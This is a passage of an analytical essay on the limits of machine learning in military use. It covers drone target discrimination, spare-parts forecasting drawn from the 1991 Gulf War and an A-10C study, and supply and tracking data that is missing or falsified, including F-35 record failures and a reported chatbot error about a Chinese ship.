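Target discrimination, by contrast, means deciding whether the object is a real tank, a decoy or a civilian lorry. The software has to compare the object with what it learned from other vehicles in other places, and distribution shift causes errors in that comparison. In the sequence above, the pilot makes this decision in the first step, so a high strike rate does not show how well software would make it.

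Suppose pilots attack 100 objects that they take for enemy vehicles, and 10 of these are decoys. With a success rate of 15%, the drones hit 13 or 14 real vehicles and one or two decoys. If guidance raises the success rate to 75%, they hit 67 or 68 real vehicles and seven or eight decoys. That is five times as many hits, but a tenth of them are still on decoys. If software chose the targets instead and was right about only 60% of them, drones with the same guidance would hit 45 real vehicles and 30 other objects.

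So far, Ukrainian forces have mostly used AI to guide drones to targets rather than to find them. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, found that most AI at the front does narrow jobs such as final guidance, route correction and target tracking, while people keep control of decisions to kill. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also left the final strike decision to an operator. Some developers want AI to do more. The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, told CSIS that it was also testing software to find targets, so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Such a drone would need to recognise targets reliably in conditions its developers had not seen, because if it chose the wrong target, accurate guidance would still take it there.

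## Forecasting aircraft spare parts: the 1991 Gulf War and the A-10C study

War also changes the demand for spare parts. An air force collects nearly all its maintenance records under garrison conditions, meaning peacetime operation at a home base with normal workloads, and uses them to decide which parts a unit should take to war. During the 1991 Gulf War, demand differed greatly from forecasts based on such records. A later study of the A-10C attack aircraft tested how much machine learning could improve these forecasts.

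### How planners fill a spares package

A US Air Force unit deploys with a readiness spares package, a stock of parts meant to last 30 days. Too many parts waste money, and too few can ground aircraft. The Air Force chooses the parts with the Aircraft Sustainability Model, software that the Logistics Management Institute (now LMI) created in the 1970s. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), the software looks for the mix of parts that keeps the most aircraft available for a given budget. Aerospace & Defense Technology breaks the calculation into four steps:

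1. Predict how many of each part will fail within 30 days.
2. Compare this with the parts on the shelf to get the expected backorders, which are requests that supply cannot fill.
3. Work out how many aircraft the backorders will ground.
4. Rank the possible purchases by how much availability each adds for its price, and turn the ranking into a shopping list.

The first step uses the Poisson distribution, a formula for counting events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If planners expect λ failures in 30 days,

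probability of exactly *k* failures = λᵏ × exp(−λ) / *k*!

Planners get λ by multiplying the planned amount of flying by the past rate of failure. Suppose they expect three pumps to fail and pack six spares. Adding up the probabilities of zero to six failures gives 97%, so the unit will run short about one time in 30. With *s* spares,

expected backorders = Σ (*k* − *s*) × probability of exactly *k* failures

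where the sum runs over every *k* above *s*. For the six pumps this comes to 0.05, or one missing pump in every 20 deployments.

An extra spare lowers expected backorders by the probability that it will be needed. That probability is about 3% for a seventh pump and 39% for a first spare radar unit with 0.5 expected failures. At $10,000 for a pump and $100,000 for a radar unit, the radar unit removes slightly more backorders per dollar, so it comes first on the list. The real software ranks parts by their effect on aircraft rather than on backorders, but the logic is similar.

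In 1991, the Air Force aimed to keep 75% of its aircraft fully mission capable during a 30-day war without resupply (Pyles and Shulman, 1995, *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*). An aircraft is fully mission capable if it can fly every type of mission assigned to its model.

The Poisson formula has one adjustable number, λ, which sets both the average number of failures and their variance, but real demand can vary more. Crawford (1988), in *Variability in the Demands for Aircraft Spare Parts*, compared Air Force data with the assumptions of such models and found large differences across many parts. The number of parts waiting for repair varied even more than the number of failures. If pump failures still average three but their variance is nine instead of three, six spares are enough only 88% of the time under the negative binomial distribution, a common replacement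 for the Poisson. A package can therefore give less protection than stated even in peacetime, when the average is right.

### Breaks per sortie in the Gulf War

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States began sending aircraft to the region. The build-up, Operation Desert Shield, lasted until the air war, Operation Desert Storm, started on the night of 16 January 1991. Pyles and Shulman, of the research organisation RAND, compared ten types of combat aircraft in the region with the same types at their home bases. They measured a change in demand that would affect any forecast based on peacetime records, although their study did not involve machine learning.

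They counted "Code 3 breaks" per sortie (one flight by one aircraft). A Code 3 break is a fault that maintainers must fix before the next mission. Breaks are an indirect measure of demand for spares, since not every break requires a new part, but the wartime supply records were too incomplete for a direct measure.

Before the war, analysts disagreed about what would happen. The standard planning models assumed that demand would rise in proportion to flying. Some analysts expected breaks per sortie to fall in a war, because aircraft seemed to fail less during busy exercises or because motivated pilots would ignore small faults. In the Gulf, breaks per sortie rose for some types and fell for others:

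| Aircraft | Breaks per sortie compared with aircraft at home | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| F-15C (air-to-air fighter) | Two to three times as many from the start | Patrols near Kuwait used almost every system, and crews expected an attack |
| F-16C (fighter, here for ground attack) | Fewer at first, then more from October | Early limits on training, followed by combat-style training and combat |
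| A-10 (ground attack) | More from the start | Strain during the sortie, perhaps from firing the gun |
| EF-111A (radar jamming) | Fewer in at least six of seven months | Crews could seldom tell whether the jammers worked |
| F-111E (bomber) | Little or no increase | High-altitude raids did not need the terrain-following system |
| F-117A (stealth bomber) | No rise at first, then more | Stricter limits on navigation errors, longer sorties and more careful crews |

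Eight of the ten types had about twice as many breaks per sortie at some point in the air war as aircraft at home had during the build-up. The exceptions were the EF-111A and the F-111E.

### Why the break rates changed

Much of the difference between the F-15C and the F-16C came from their missions. F-15Cs began combat patrols as soon as they arrived, with weapons mounted and nearly every system in use, whereas many peacetime training flights use only some of an aircraft's systems. At first, F-16Cs and other attack aircraft could not practise low-level tactics or drop practice weapons because the host countries objected, so faults in the unused systems stayed hidden until combat-style training began.

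The EF-111A's break rate was probably low because faults went undetected, not because its equipment failed less often. Some jammer faults can be detected only in flight, using instruments on the ground that measure the signal. The Air Force could not set up a test range with these instruments in the region, because transmitting would have revealed what it knew about Iraq's air defences. When a specialist squadron tested the jammers on 13 of the aircraft, reported breaks rose for a while. After the first days of the air war, Iraq used its air defences much less, so crews again had little evidence of whether their jamming worked. A forecasting model trained on these records would predict that jammers need fewer parts in a war.

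For the F-117A, the definition of a fault changed. The aircraft flew much longer sorties than at home, so errors in its inertial navigation system, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, had more time to build up. In October 1990, the wing set a stricter limit on these errors. Maintainers then removed many units that would have passed before, and had to bring spares from supply up to the new standard. Crews also began to classify some navigation faults as Code 3 that they had treated as minor in peacetime. Including minor faults, deployed F-117As had 0.36 breaks per sortie, compared with 0.29 at home.

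This is a concept shift, because a navigation unit with the same drift and flying hours counted as working in July and broken in October.

Crews on other aircraft also became more careful. Just before the air war, senior commanders told them to take no unnecessary risks, saying there was "nothing on Iraqi soil worth dying for". Reported breaks on the F-15E, F-4G, RF-4C and F-117A rose in late January, which fits this instruction, but the start of combat could also explain the rise.

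Pyles and Shulman used aborted sorties to separate physical strain from other causes of the extra breaks. Most equipment-related aborts happen when the crew switches on the power or shortly after take-off, so if strain during the flight were the only cause, faults reported after landing would increase but aborts would not. Only the A-10 clearly fitted this pattern. For most other types, aborts also rose, but by less than breaks, so strain seems to have been one cause among several. The test isn't conclusive, because one reviewer suggested that crews already in the air tried harder to complete their missions, which would also have kept aborts low.

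Longer flights do not explain why the A-10 had more breaks in the Gulf. Its sorties averaged about an hour at home and almost twice that in the Gulf by November, but the increase in breaks was large at first and became smaller as the sorties grew longer.

Demand for particular parts was hard to predict even in hindsight. Pyles and Shulman expected the F-117A's navigation and infrared targeting systems to account for a much larger share of its breaks in the war than at home, because crews depended on both to hit their targets. The share was 30.6% for deployed aircraft and 29.0% for those at home. It differed so little because the rest of the aircraft also broke more often in the war, not just these two systems.

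Pyles and Shulman conclude that nobody could have predicted the demand accurately and that data from this war cannot improve predictions for the next one. They support the first claim well, since demand depended on tactics, local politics, distances and Iraq's decisions. The second claim is slightly overstated, because even if the exact pattern may never recur, planners can still learn from the data that breaks per sortie might double or triple, or might appear to fall because crews cannot detect faults.

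### Six spares and twelve failures

Deployed fighters flew about twice as many sorties as those at home, 1.0 a day per aircraft compared with 0.51. Where breaks per sortie also doubled, crews reported about four times as many breaks per day. If demand for the pump also quadruples, the unit can expect 12 failures in 30 days instead of three, and the probability that six spares are enough falls from 97% to 5%.

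The expected backorders rise from 0.05 to about 6. If a squadron has 24 aircraft with one pump each, and nobody repairs the failed pumps or takes working ones from other aircraft, about six aircraft will be out of action by the end of the month. A shortage of one kind of part would then ground a quarter of the squadron, the most that the 75% goal allows. The squadron would need 19 spares to restore the original protection.

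The priorities in the shopping list would also be wrong. If demand for the radar unit has not changed, the seventh pump, which ranked just below it, would now remove about 24 times as many backorders per dollar. An air force that responded by buying a little more of everything would spend much of the money on parts it did not need.

Planners can correct for part of the increase beforehand. The official calculation in 1991 already included a surge in sorties at the start of a war. If planners expect sorties to double and plan for six failures, they need 11 spares for 98% protection. If breaks per sortie then also double, those 11 spares will be enough 46% of the time, which is much better than 5%, but the unit would still run short in most deployments.

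### How the aircraft kept flying

Shortages on this scale did not ground the deployed fighters. During the build-up, every deployed type exceeded the goal of having 75% of its aircraft mission capable. In the air war, the rate fell by less than five percentage points for most types, but by more than ten for the F-4G, the EF-111A and the F-117A. The comparison with the goal is slightly generous, because an aircraft counted as mission capable if it could fly its assigned mission, while the goal required it to be able to fly all its missions.

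Pyles and Shulman attribute this performance partly to plentiful resources. For most aircraft types, only some of the fleet went to the Gulf, so the deployed units could draw on the people, equipment and parts of those that stayed behind. The deployed units had full spares kits and later received more, and depots at home increased their repairs. But the depots had to guess what the units would need, and they sent too many of some parts and too few of others. The unneeded parts took up space on transport aircraft.

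Improvised resupply filled many of the gaps. A command centre in Virginia searched US bases for parts that deployed units had requested and sent them to Charleston, South Carolina. From there, a daily cargo flight called Desert Express carried them to Saudi Arabia in just over a day, and local flights took them to the units' bases. Repair shops in Germany and Britain shortened the wait for engines and electronics.

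Fast resupply can protect a unit better than an accurate forecast can. Suppose a replacement pump arrives three days after each failure. Even at 12 failures a month, an average of only 1.2 pumps are on order at any time, and the probability that more than six are on order is about 0.03%. Six spares, which would almost certainly have run out otherwise, are now enough, even with the same forecast. This works only if replacement pumps are available elsewhere and the flights carrying them can reach the unit.

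Supporting the aircraft in the Gulf left some of those at home less ready to fly. In several fleets, the share of home-based aircraft that were mission capable fell below 75%, although they were flying only at peacetime rates. By the end of the war, some units at home had as few as four working jamming pods. Almost all F-15Es, F-111Fs and F-117As had been sent to the Gulf, leaving few others to take parts from, so spares for them were particularly hard to get.

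Formal calculations may ignore this kind of improvisation. Abell, Carter and colleagues (1993), in *Estimating Requirements for Aircraft Recoverable Spares and Depot Repair*, found that the Air Force's system for setting spares requirements left out many uncertainties and many of the adjustments managers routinely made. These omissions can offset each other, so a unit can keep flying with a bad forecast. The number of aircraft available is then a poor test of the forecast's accuracy.

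### Machine learning and the A-10C

Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) of RAND, in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, tested whether machine learning could replace the first step of the spares calculation, predicting failures. They developed several models from historical data on the A-10C and compared the models' predictions with those of the Air Force's existing software. They checked the predictions retrospectively, against failures that had already happened.

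The existing method predicted failures poorly for many parts. Machine learning predicted them better and was much more cost-effective as a result. Zhang and colleagues still recommend using it case by case rather than for every part. They also found that updating the existing method with data brought it quite close to the machine-learning model.

The simpler fix can work so well because the accuracy of a Poisson forecast depends on its λ. Suppose the planning figure for a part is three failures a month, but recent records show an average of one. Using the new figure cuts the requirement from six spares to three, with about the same protection against running out. A machine-learning model could also detect the lower rate, and might account for older aircraft needing the part more often, but most of the saving comes from replacing the outdated figure.

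Posadas, Kruger and colleagues had less encouraging results with a Navy fighter, the F/A-18E/F, in *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (2020). They tried to predict orders for parts of its generator converter unit, which was among the main reasons aircraft were unavailable. None of their machine-learning models improved on the forecasts of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores parts for the US armed forces. The best models consistently predicted too little demand.

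The two studies' results may differ because their baselines did. The Defense Logistics Agency already based its statistical forecasts on past demand, whereas the Air Force's figures for the A-10C could be improved a lot. That would fit RAND's finding that most of the gain came from updated data. The parts and records also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

Posadas and colleagues blame the poor result on sparse data, because units rarely order most parts. Their predictions were better for maintenance jobs, which happen more often than orders for any single part. They suggest predicting the jobs first, then listing the parts each job usually needs. Their employer, LMI, recommends its own simulation software as an alternative to machine learning and claims it is more accurate. That claim needs independent testing because LMI has an interest in selling the software.

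Neither study solves the problem that appeared in the Gulf. The improvement Zhang and colleagues measured applies to peacetime. They state that machine learning cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, and that it is unclear whether packages based on peacetime data would be adequate in a war. Their models also could not estimate truly rare failures, which may be more common in combat.

Even in peacetime, staff have to extract maintenance records by hand, using scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that the Air Force build an automated data pipeline before using machine learning on a large scale. They would also limit machine learning to predicting failures and keep the existing software for choosing which depot should supply which base. Splitting the failures among many bases and depots would leave too few examples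 of each for a model to learn from.

### Remedies for wartime demand

Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to prefer overprediction for parts that rarely fail. In ordinary training, a model may lose the same number of points for predicting one part too many as for one too few. If a unit needs a part in only one month out of ten, the model then scores best by always predicting zero. Developers can instead charge *a* points for each missing part and *b* points for each surplus one. The best forecast is then the smallest stock that covers demand with probability

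*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a missing pump carries a penalty of nine points and a surplus pump one point, the target is a 90% chance of having enough spares. A unit that expects three failures then needs five spares. But the probabilities still come from peacetime. Even a penalty ratio of 999 to 1 raises the stock to only ten spares, which would be enough just 35% of the time if the true average were 12.

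They also suggest survival analysis, which estimates how long each installed part will last from its age, use and other measurements, instead of counting orders per month. Survival models are attractive for rare failures because they also use data from parts that have not failed, each of which has lasted at least to its current age. They can also account for heavier flying if developers measure a part's life in use rather than calendar time.

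The Air Force forecasts demand for spare parts from flying hours. *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements* compared this method with forecasts based on sorties, using the F-16 and B-52 fleets, and found that demand on certain aircraft followed sorties more closely. The choice of measure can matter much more in war than in peace. At home, the two measures give similar forecasts if sortie length is steady. In the Gulf, sorties per aircraft doubled, but flying hours rose to more than four times the level at home. For a pump expected to fail three times at home, the forecast would be about six failures based on sorties and 14 based on flying hours.

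If the true figure was 12, the forecast based on hours would have come closer, possibly by luck. The A-10's breaks increased by less as its sorties became longer, the opposite of what a simple flying-hours model predicts. A better survival model might include altitude, weapons fired and systems used. Planners would then have to forecast those too, and peacetime records may contain few examples of the combinations that occur in war.

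Planners can also write scenarios and estimate demand for each. Suppose they think demand for the pump has a 50% chance of staying at three, a 25% chance of doubling and a 25% chance of quadrupling. To have at least a 97% chance overall of having enough pumps, they must pack 16 instead of six. If demand turns out to be normal, about 13 will go unused.

Scenarios can show risks that past data do not contain, but someone has to choose the scenarios and their probabilities. Throughout the 1980s, Air Force planners prepared mainly for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact and treated other wars as smaller versions of it. The Gulf War had a long build-up, high-altitude bombing and an opponent that soon stopped using much of its air defence, so demand for spare parts followed a different pattern. Planning for a range of scenarios is safer than planning for a single worst case, but it costs more.

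Retraining during a war could correct some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues state that regular retraining can ensure that models adapt, but this depends on how quickly new failure data arrive. If the pump's failure rate quadruples on the first day, the unit should expect four failures in ten days instead of one. By then, it has used four of its six spares, and the rest will last about five more days. Four failures are also weaker evidence of a change than they seem, because in a package with 500 kinds of parts that each had the pump's old failure rate, about ten would show four or more failures in ten days by chance.

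An increase across the whole aircraft would be clear much sooner. Suppose the squadron flies 24 sorties a day and normally has breaks on 15% of them. In three days, it should have about 11 breaks, or 22 if the rate has doubled. At the normal rate, 22 or more breaks would occur in fewer than one in 500 such periods. The forecaster could then raise the forecast for every part at once and adjust individual parts as their own data came in. But for an F-111E, this would have increased orders for terrain-following parts just as demand for them fell.

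Posadas and colleagues propose searching automatically for such change points, as a sign that a forecast needs a different model. But if the next delivery takes 30 days, even a perfect correction on day ten is too late for the current spares package.

Flexible support therefore has the best wartime evidence of any remedy. Pyles and Shulman recommend relying more on fast transport and repair, and less on huge stocks chosen in advance. A technician who can repair several kinds of equipment, or a cargo flight that can carry any part, is useful whichever forecast was wrong, while a spare radar unit helps only if a radar unit fails. Pyles and Shulman studied a single war in which several things changed at once, so they could not measure how much each adaptation contributed.

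This approach would be harder to use if an opponent attacked bases, aircraft or communications. Desert Express depended on working airfields and reliable messages about which parts units needed. Pyles and Shulman also warned that a smaller Air Force would have fewer idle units to borrow from. A force that expects its supply flights to be interrupted needs larger stocks at the front, even though many of those parts will not be the ones it needs.

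### Predictive maintenance in practice

Predictive maintenance applies similar methods to individual machines. Sensors take measurements such as vibration or temperature, and software estimates which part is likely to fail so that maintainers can replace it beforehand. This could help in a war, because the measurements may show the effects of rougher missions before the parts fail. But if combat damages parts in ways that do not appear in the training data, the software's estimates may be wrong.

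The US armed forces have been slow to act on these predictions. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems and has begun to introduce predictive maintenance. Global Defence Technology's *In pursuit of failure* (2024) quotes the auditors' finding that the services had pilot programmes on some weapons but did not regularly replace parts based on the forecasts.

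This limits what the Pentagon can learn about the forecasts in use. If maintainers do not follow them, nobody finds out how much they would improve readiness. But when maintainers replace a part early because of a forecast, they cannot tell from its record whether the warning was right, since the part was removed before it could fail. Developers can partly solve this by inspecting the removed parts for wear, or by leaving some parts in place where a failure would not be dangerous.

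Vendors describe the technology more favourably. On its web page *US Air Force*, C3 AI describes PANDA, a toolkit meant to identify components at risk of failure and ensure that the right parts are available. This is the company's account of what it designed the product to do, not independent evidence that it works in peace or in war.

Hendricks, who works for the contractor Leidos, quotes a 2022 report in which the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the department could not forecast joint logistics needs accurately and on time. The Inspector General called this an "unmitigated risk" to the department's ability to plan and support operations. The finding covers needs across the armed forces, so it does not show how well any particular model predicts demand for aircraft parts.

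Even when a forecast puts the right parts on the shelf, aircraft can stay grounded if a unit lacks trained maintainers to install them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*, an analyst named Venable doubts that the Air Force could repair its aircraft even with plenty of spares, because it has too few qualified maintainers. During the Gulf War, many units had enough trained maintainers to double their sorties even though breaks per sortie also doubled.

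## Supply and tracking data that are cut off or falsified

During the Gulf War, fast resupply could make up for bad forecasts because units could report which parts they needed. If an opponent jams the network or a server fails, planners lose these reports and a forecasting model loses its inputs. The model will usually still produce a forecast from whatever data have arrived.

### How one report reaches a forecast

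Suppose a unit uses exactly 100 batteries a day and reports this every evening. A clerk types in the number, and a server at the base sends the report when it has a connection. A central server files the report by unit and date. Cleaning software then removes duplicates, fills gaps and builds a table with one row per unit and day, from which the model forecasts demand. A fault at any step can change the result:

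| Step | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The clerk, or an intruder with the clerk's password, types 1,000 instead of 100 | The average over ten days rises from 100 to 190 |
| Sending | The link fails for three days, then four reports arrive at once and the central server files them by date of arrival | The record reads 0, 0, 0, 400, so the average is right but use seems to vary wildly |
| Receipt | The report arrives but the confirmation gets lost, so the base sends the report again | If both copies stay in the table, that day's use doubles to 200 |
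| Cleaning | Three of ten reports never arrive, and the software enters zeros | The average falls to 70 |
| Forecasting | The latest report is five days old and lists 500 batteries in stock | The unit may have none left |

Late reports can lead to too much stock as well as too little. The four bunched reports have a standard deviation of about 173 batteries a day, even though the unit's actual use is constant. With a 90% service target and seven days for review and delivery, the stock rule described earlier for spare parts would add about 590 unneeded batteries as a safety margin.

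An empty cell in the table may stop the software or produce an error message, which leads somebody to investigate. Programmers sometimes fill empty cells with zeros to keep the software running. Because zero is a valid number, no error then alerts anyone that data are missing.

Falsified reports have the same effects as typing errors, but an opponent can choose which unit to target and when. Lowering a unit's figures leaves it short of supplies, and raising them diverts supplies from other units. Adding 10% to each day's figure is much harder to notice than an obvious outlier such as 1,000, because the unit just looks slightly busier.

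### Reports that vanish when use is highest

How much harm missing reports do depends on why they are missing. Write *y* for a unit's use on a given day and *z* for what the planner knows anyway, such as which unit it is. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- Data are missing completely at random if every report has the same chance of arriving, for example because a server fails on random days.
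- Data are missing at random if P(report arrives, given *y* and *z*) = P(report arrives, given *z*). Mountain units might have worse reception than coastal ones, but the chance does not depend on how much a unit used that day.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on *y* even when the planner knows *z*. A day of heavy fighting can both use up supplies and cut the link.

Suppose two quiet units use 100 items a day each and their reports arrive on 95% of days, while two fighting units use 400 each and their reports arrive on 30% of days. True average use is 250. The average of the received reports is

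(2 × 0.95 × 100 + 2 × 0.30 × 400) / (2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.30) = 172

If the software counts missing reports as zero, it divides the same total by all four units and gets about 108. The error grows as fewer of the fighting units' reports arrive:

| Reports arriving from fighting units | Average of received reports | Average with missing reports as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | 238 |
| 60% | 216 | 168 |
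| 30% | 172 | 108 |
| 10% | 129 | 68 |

The four units need 1,000 items a day, but a planner who relies on the table with zeros at the 30% rate sends 430. If each unit's share follows its own record, a fighting unit gets 120 a day instead of the 400 it needs. Once its reserves are gone, it can use only those 120. The records will then show low demand even if the network recovers and every report arrives, because they measure use rather than need.

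A planner who knows which unit sent each report can correct the estimate in the original example by averaging each unit's reports first. This gives 100 for the quiet units, 400 for the fighting ones and 250 overall. But the correction fails if a unit's reports are less likely to arrive on the days it uses the most. Suppose a fighting unit uses 200 items on half of its days and 600 on the other half, and its reports arrive on 50% of the light days and 10% of the heavy ones. Its true average is still 400 and 30% of its reports still arrive, but those reports average about 267.

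The planner could not detect this error from the received reports. If the planner knows only that the unit cannot use more than 800 items a day, the true average could be anywhere from 80 (if the unit used nothing on the missing days) to 640 (if it used the maximum on all of them).

A test on held-back data would not reveal the error either, because the "correct" answers come from the same reports. The model that forecasts 172 would appear unbiased when compared with the reports that arrived, as would the model that forecasts 108 when compared with the table full of zeros.

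### Missing records and grounded F-35s

The best-documented failures of this kind concern the F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which the Pentagon has since renamed the Operational Data Integrated Network. According to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), staff take a memory device from the aircraft after a flight and load its maintenance data into the squadron's server. The data then go to a national server and on to a single central computer unit owned by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

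In June 2017, a software update to ALIS disrupted flying at a single Marine Corps squadron in Yuma, Arizona. The system did not display maintenance codes properly, according to Breaking Defense (2017), but the aircraft had no fault. The commander suspended flights on 22 June, and the squadron resumed them the next day, according to a Marine Corps statement carried by Inside Defense.

Missing parts records caused longer delays. Some F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and an aircraft needs a complete set of these records to be cleared for flight. Nextgov's *Sustainment issues plague F-35’s logistics IT backbone* (2020) reports that the records can become corrupted between Lockheed Martin and the Air Force, or contain data-entry errors. Of 263 spare parts that one location received in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. When a record is missing, ALIS,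 the F-35's logistics system, signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often even though maintainers know that the part is sound and correctly installed.

GAO found that unresolved ALIS problems at one location, mainly missing and inaccurate parts records, kept aircraft on the ground for 9,262 hours in the year to September 2019, or 9% of possible flight hours. The figure covers only that location, and the Pentagon had not worked out how ALIS affected readiness across the F-35 fleet.

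Grounding an aircraft when a record is missing is safer than entering a zero, because someone then has to deal with the gap. But frequent false alarms weaken this protection. Users at one location said their leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. Users also warned that squadrons could start ignoring alerts, including one about a real fault. One commander usually made maintainers fix the data before a flight but said that in a war his squadron would fly without waiting for the fixes.

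GAO describes ALIS as a logistics information system with more than 65 applications, though Gizmodo calls it an "AI system". Neither source attributes the failures to a learned model, and software can check whether a record exists without one. The failures still matter for learned models because developers might train one on these data. If they treated every grounding as a sign of a broken part, the model would learn to predict paperwork faults.

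### Parts missing from the Pentagon's own records

The F-35 programme has about 26 million parts, worth roughly $31 billion, at more than 700 sites worldwide. In November 2026, GAO reported in *F-35 Program* that the Pentagon's records of these parts were outdated, inaccurate and incomplete. *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026) reports that about 17,000 parts, worth some $1.3 billion, were not in the property system. The main contractors usually had their own records of these parts, but GAO warned that those could also be wrong.

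The missing parts are few but make up about 4% of the total value. They are unlikely to be missing at random. A GAO spokesperson told Cook that the parts may be waiting for repair, undergoing maintenance or on their way to or from a repair site. Parts in repair have often failed, so a model trained only on the recorded parts could underestimate how often parts fail.

UA.News' *Pentagon nie może śledzić ponad 17 tys. części do F-35*, which draws on reporting by Breaking Defense, explains that contractors send data on the shared pool of F-35 parts only once a quarter, so some entries may be more than three months old. The programme office has no procedure for checking the data before entering them. In a submission from December 2025, only 29% of the records had serial numbers. Without a serial number, software cannot determine whether two identical entries are two parts or one part reported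 twice. Developers also can't follow a part from installation to failure, and the survival models suggested for rare failures need that history.

TRT Haber's *ABD'de F-35 uçaklarına ait yaklaşık 17 bin yedek parçanın Pentagon sisteminde kayıtlı* reports that about 6% of the records in a dataset from December 2025 valued a part at one cent or less. GAO considers this a possible sign of data errors. If the Air Force's spares software used such a price for an expensive part, it would put that part at the top of its shopping list. The published accounts don't report that this has happened, or that anyone has trained a model on these records.

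### False positions and planted data

Tracking data are easier to falsify from outside than supply records because some of them travel by open radio. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System to help avoid collisions. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, so an opponent can transmit a fake satellite signal that makes the ship calculate and broadcast a wrong position. An opponent can also broadcast messages using the identity of a ship that is somewhere else.

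A model might use a supply ship's position and speed to forecast when it will arrive. If a false signal makes a ship sailing at 30 km/h appear 300 km closer to port than it is, the forecast will be ten hours too early. A sudden 300 km jump in the reported position would reveal the deception, but an error that grows by 1 km an hour would look like ordinary sailing.

The Chinese military teaches troops to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's data pipeline and to swamp battlefield computers with noise, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). It also drills its own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. This training is good evidence that China takes data deception seriously, but it doesn't show how well the deception works against a real opponent.

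### The Chinese ship report

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report prepared with AI had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Its account relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. Later articles mostly repeat CNN's story, so they add little independent confirmation. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had made an official statement. The article gives this sequence:

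1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo list. This reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
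4. US forces made plans for armed personnel to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

Unlike the F-35 failures, this case involved a learned model, but it was a chatbot, not a target recogniser or a supply forecaster. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Hindustan Times attributes it to the chatbot.

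Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* cites the case in an argument about attacks on data, but neither it nor the other accounts report that anyone planted false information. The chatbot may have misread a genuine cargo list, since some industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. It may also have mixed up records of different ships, or the original reporting may have been wrong.

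The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Proof of where a document came from protects against forgery, but it wouldn't have helped if the chatbot misread a genuine cargo list. In that case, someone who knew the goods would have had to read the list.

The second use of AI may have made the error harder to catch. Unless the author identifies the source, a standard report looks the same whether its main claim comes from an intercepted message or a chatbot's guess. Intelligence experts cited by Hindustan Times say the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

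Nuclear components are also very rare cargo, so most flags from even an accurate tool would be false alarms, as with the target detector in the earlier example. A flag alone would therefore be a poor reason to board.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to record more about each report. If a report carries the date of use as well as the date of arrival, the central server can assign late data to the right day. A unique number for each report lets software delete duplicates, and a separate code for "no report" prevents missing data from being recorded as zeros. A digital signature can show who sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but a clerk can still sign a wrong number, and an intruder can sign a false report with a stolen key. Signatures also require staff to manage keys, including in units that have lost their connection.

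Cross-checks can catch some false content. For supplies, the records should satisfy

stock now = last stock + deliveries − use

Suppose a unit had 1,000 items, received 300 and reported using 300. It should have 1,000 left. If a count finds 600, then 400 are unaccounted for, although the count alone can't establish whether the unit used them, lost them or never received the delivery. Tracking data can be checked in a similar way. If a cargo ship reports two positions 400 km apart within two hours, the implied speed is at least 200 km/h, which no cargo ship can reach. Satellite images or radar tracks can expose false positions that imply a plausible speed.

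This works only if the sources are independent. If the Pentagon copies a contractor's wrong figure into its own system, the two records will agree. Physical counts avoid this problem but are expensive. UA.News reports that the F-35 office has spent at least $17 million on inventories since fiscal year 2020, and that the latest one did not fully confirm that the parts existed or matched the records.

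When no new data arrive, a forecast should become less certain with time. Suppose the last report showed 1,000 items in stock, and the unit uses 100 a day on average with a standard deviation of 30. If the days vary independently, then after *k* days of silence

expected stock = 1,000 − 100 × *k*

standard deviation = 30 × √*k*

After four days, this gives 600 items with a standard deviation of 60. But the formula assumes that the unit is still quiet. If it has been fighting and using 400 a day, it ran out after two and a half days. The range therefore has to allow for a change in the rate of use as well as ordinary variation. Planners then have to send larger reserves to every silent unit, including those that turn out not to need them.

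Developers can also train a model to work with missing inputs. They take complete records, delete some of the inputs, and flag each gap. The model then learns to predict actual supply use from the remaining inputs and the flags. Such a model may be slightly less accurate when no inputs are missing, because it learns to rely less on any one input.

The pattern of deletions helps predict the missing figures. In the example with four units, a missing report comes from a fighting unit 93% of the time (0.70 / 0.75), so the best forecast for a unit whose report is missing is about 380 items a day. A model could learn this if someone later recovered the true figures, for instance from the units' own logs.

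If developers instead delete reports at random from peacetime records, in which every unit uses about 100, the model learns to treat missing reports as unrelated to use and forecasts 100. This works well when a server fault drops reports at random, but badly during an attack. It would be more realistic to delete all of a unit's reports for several days at a time, more often when use is high, but the developers would have to guess the pattern.

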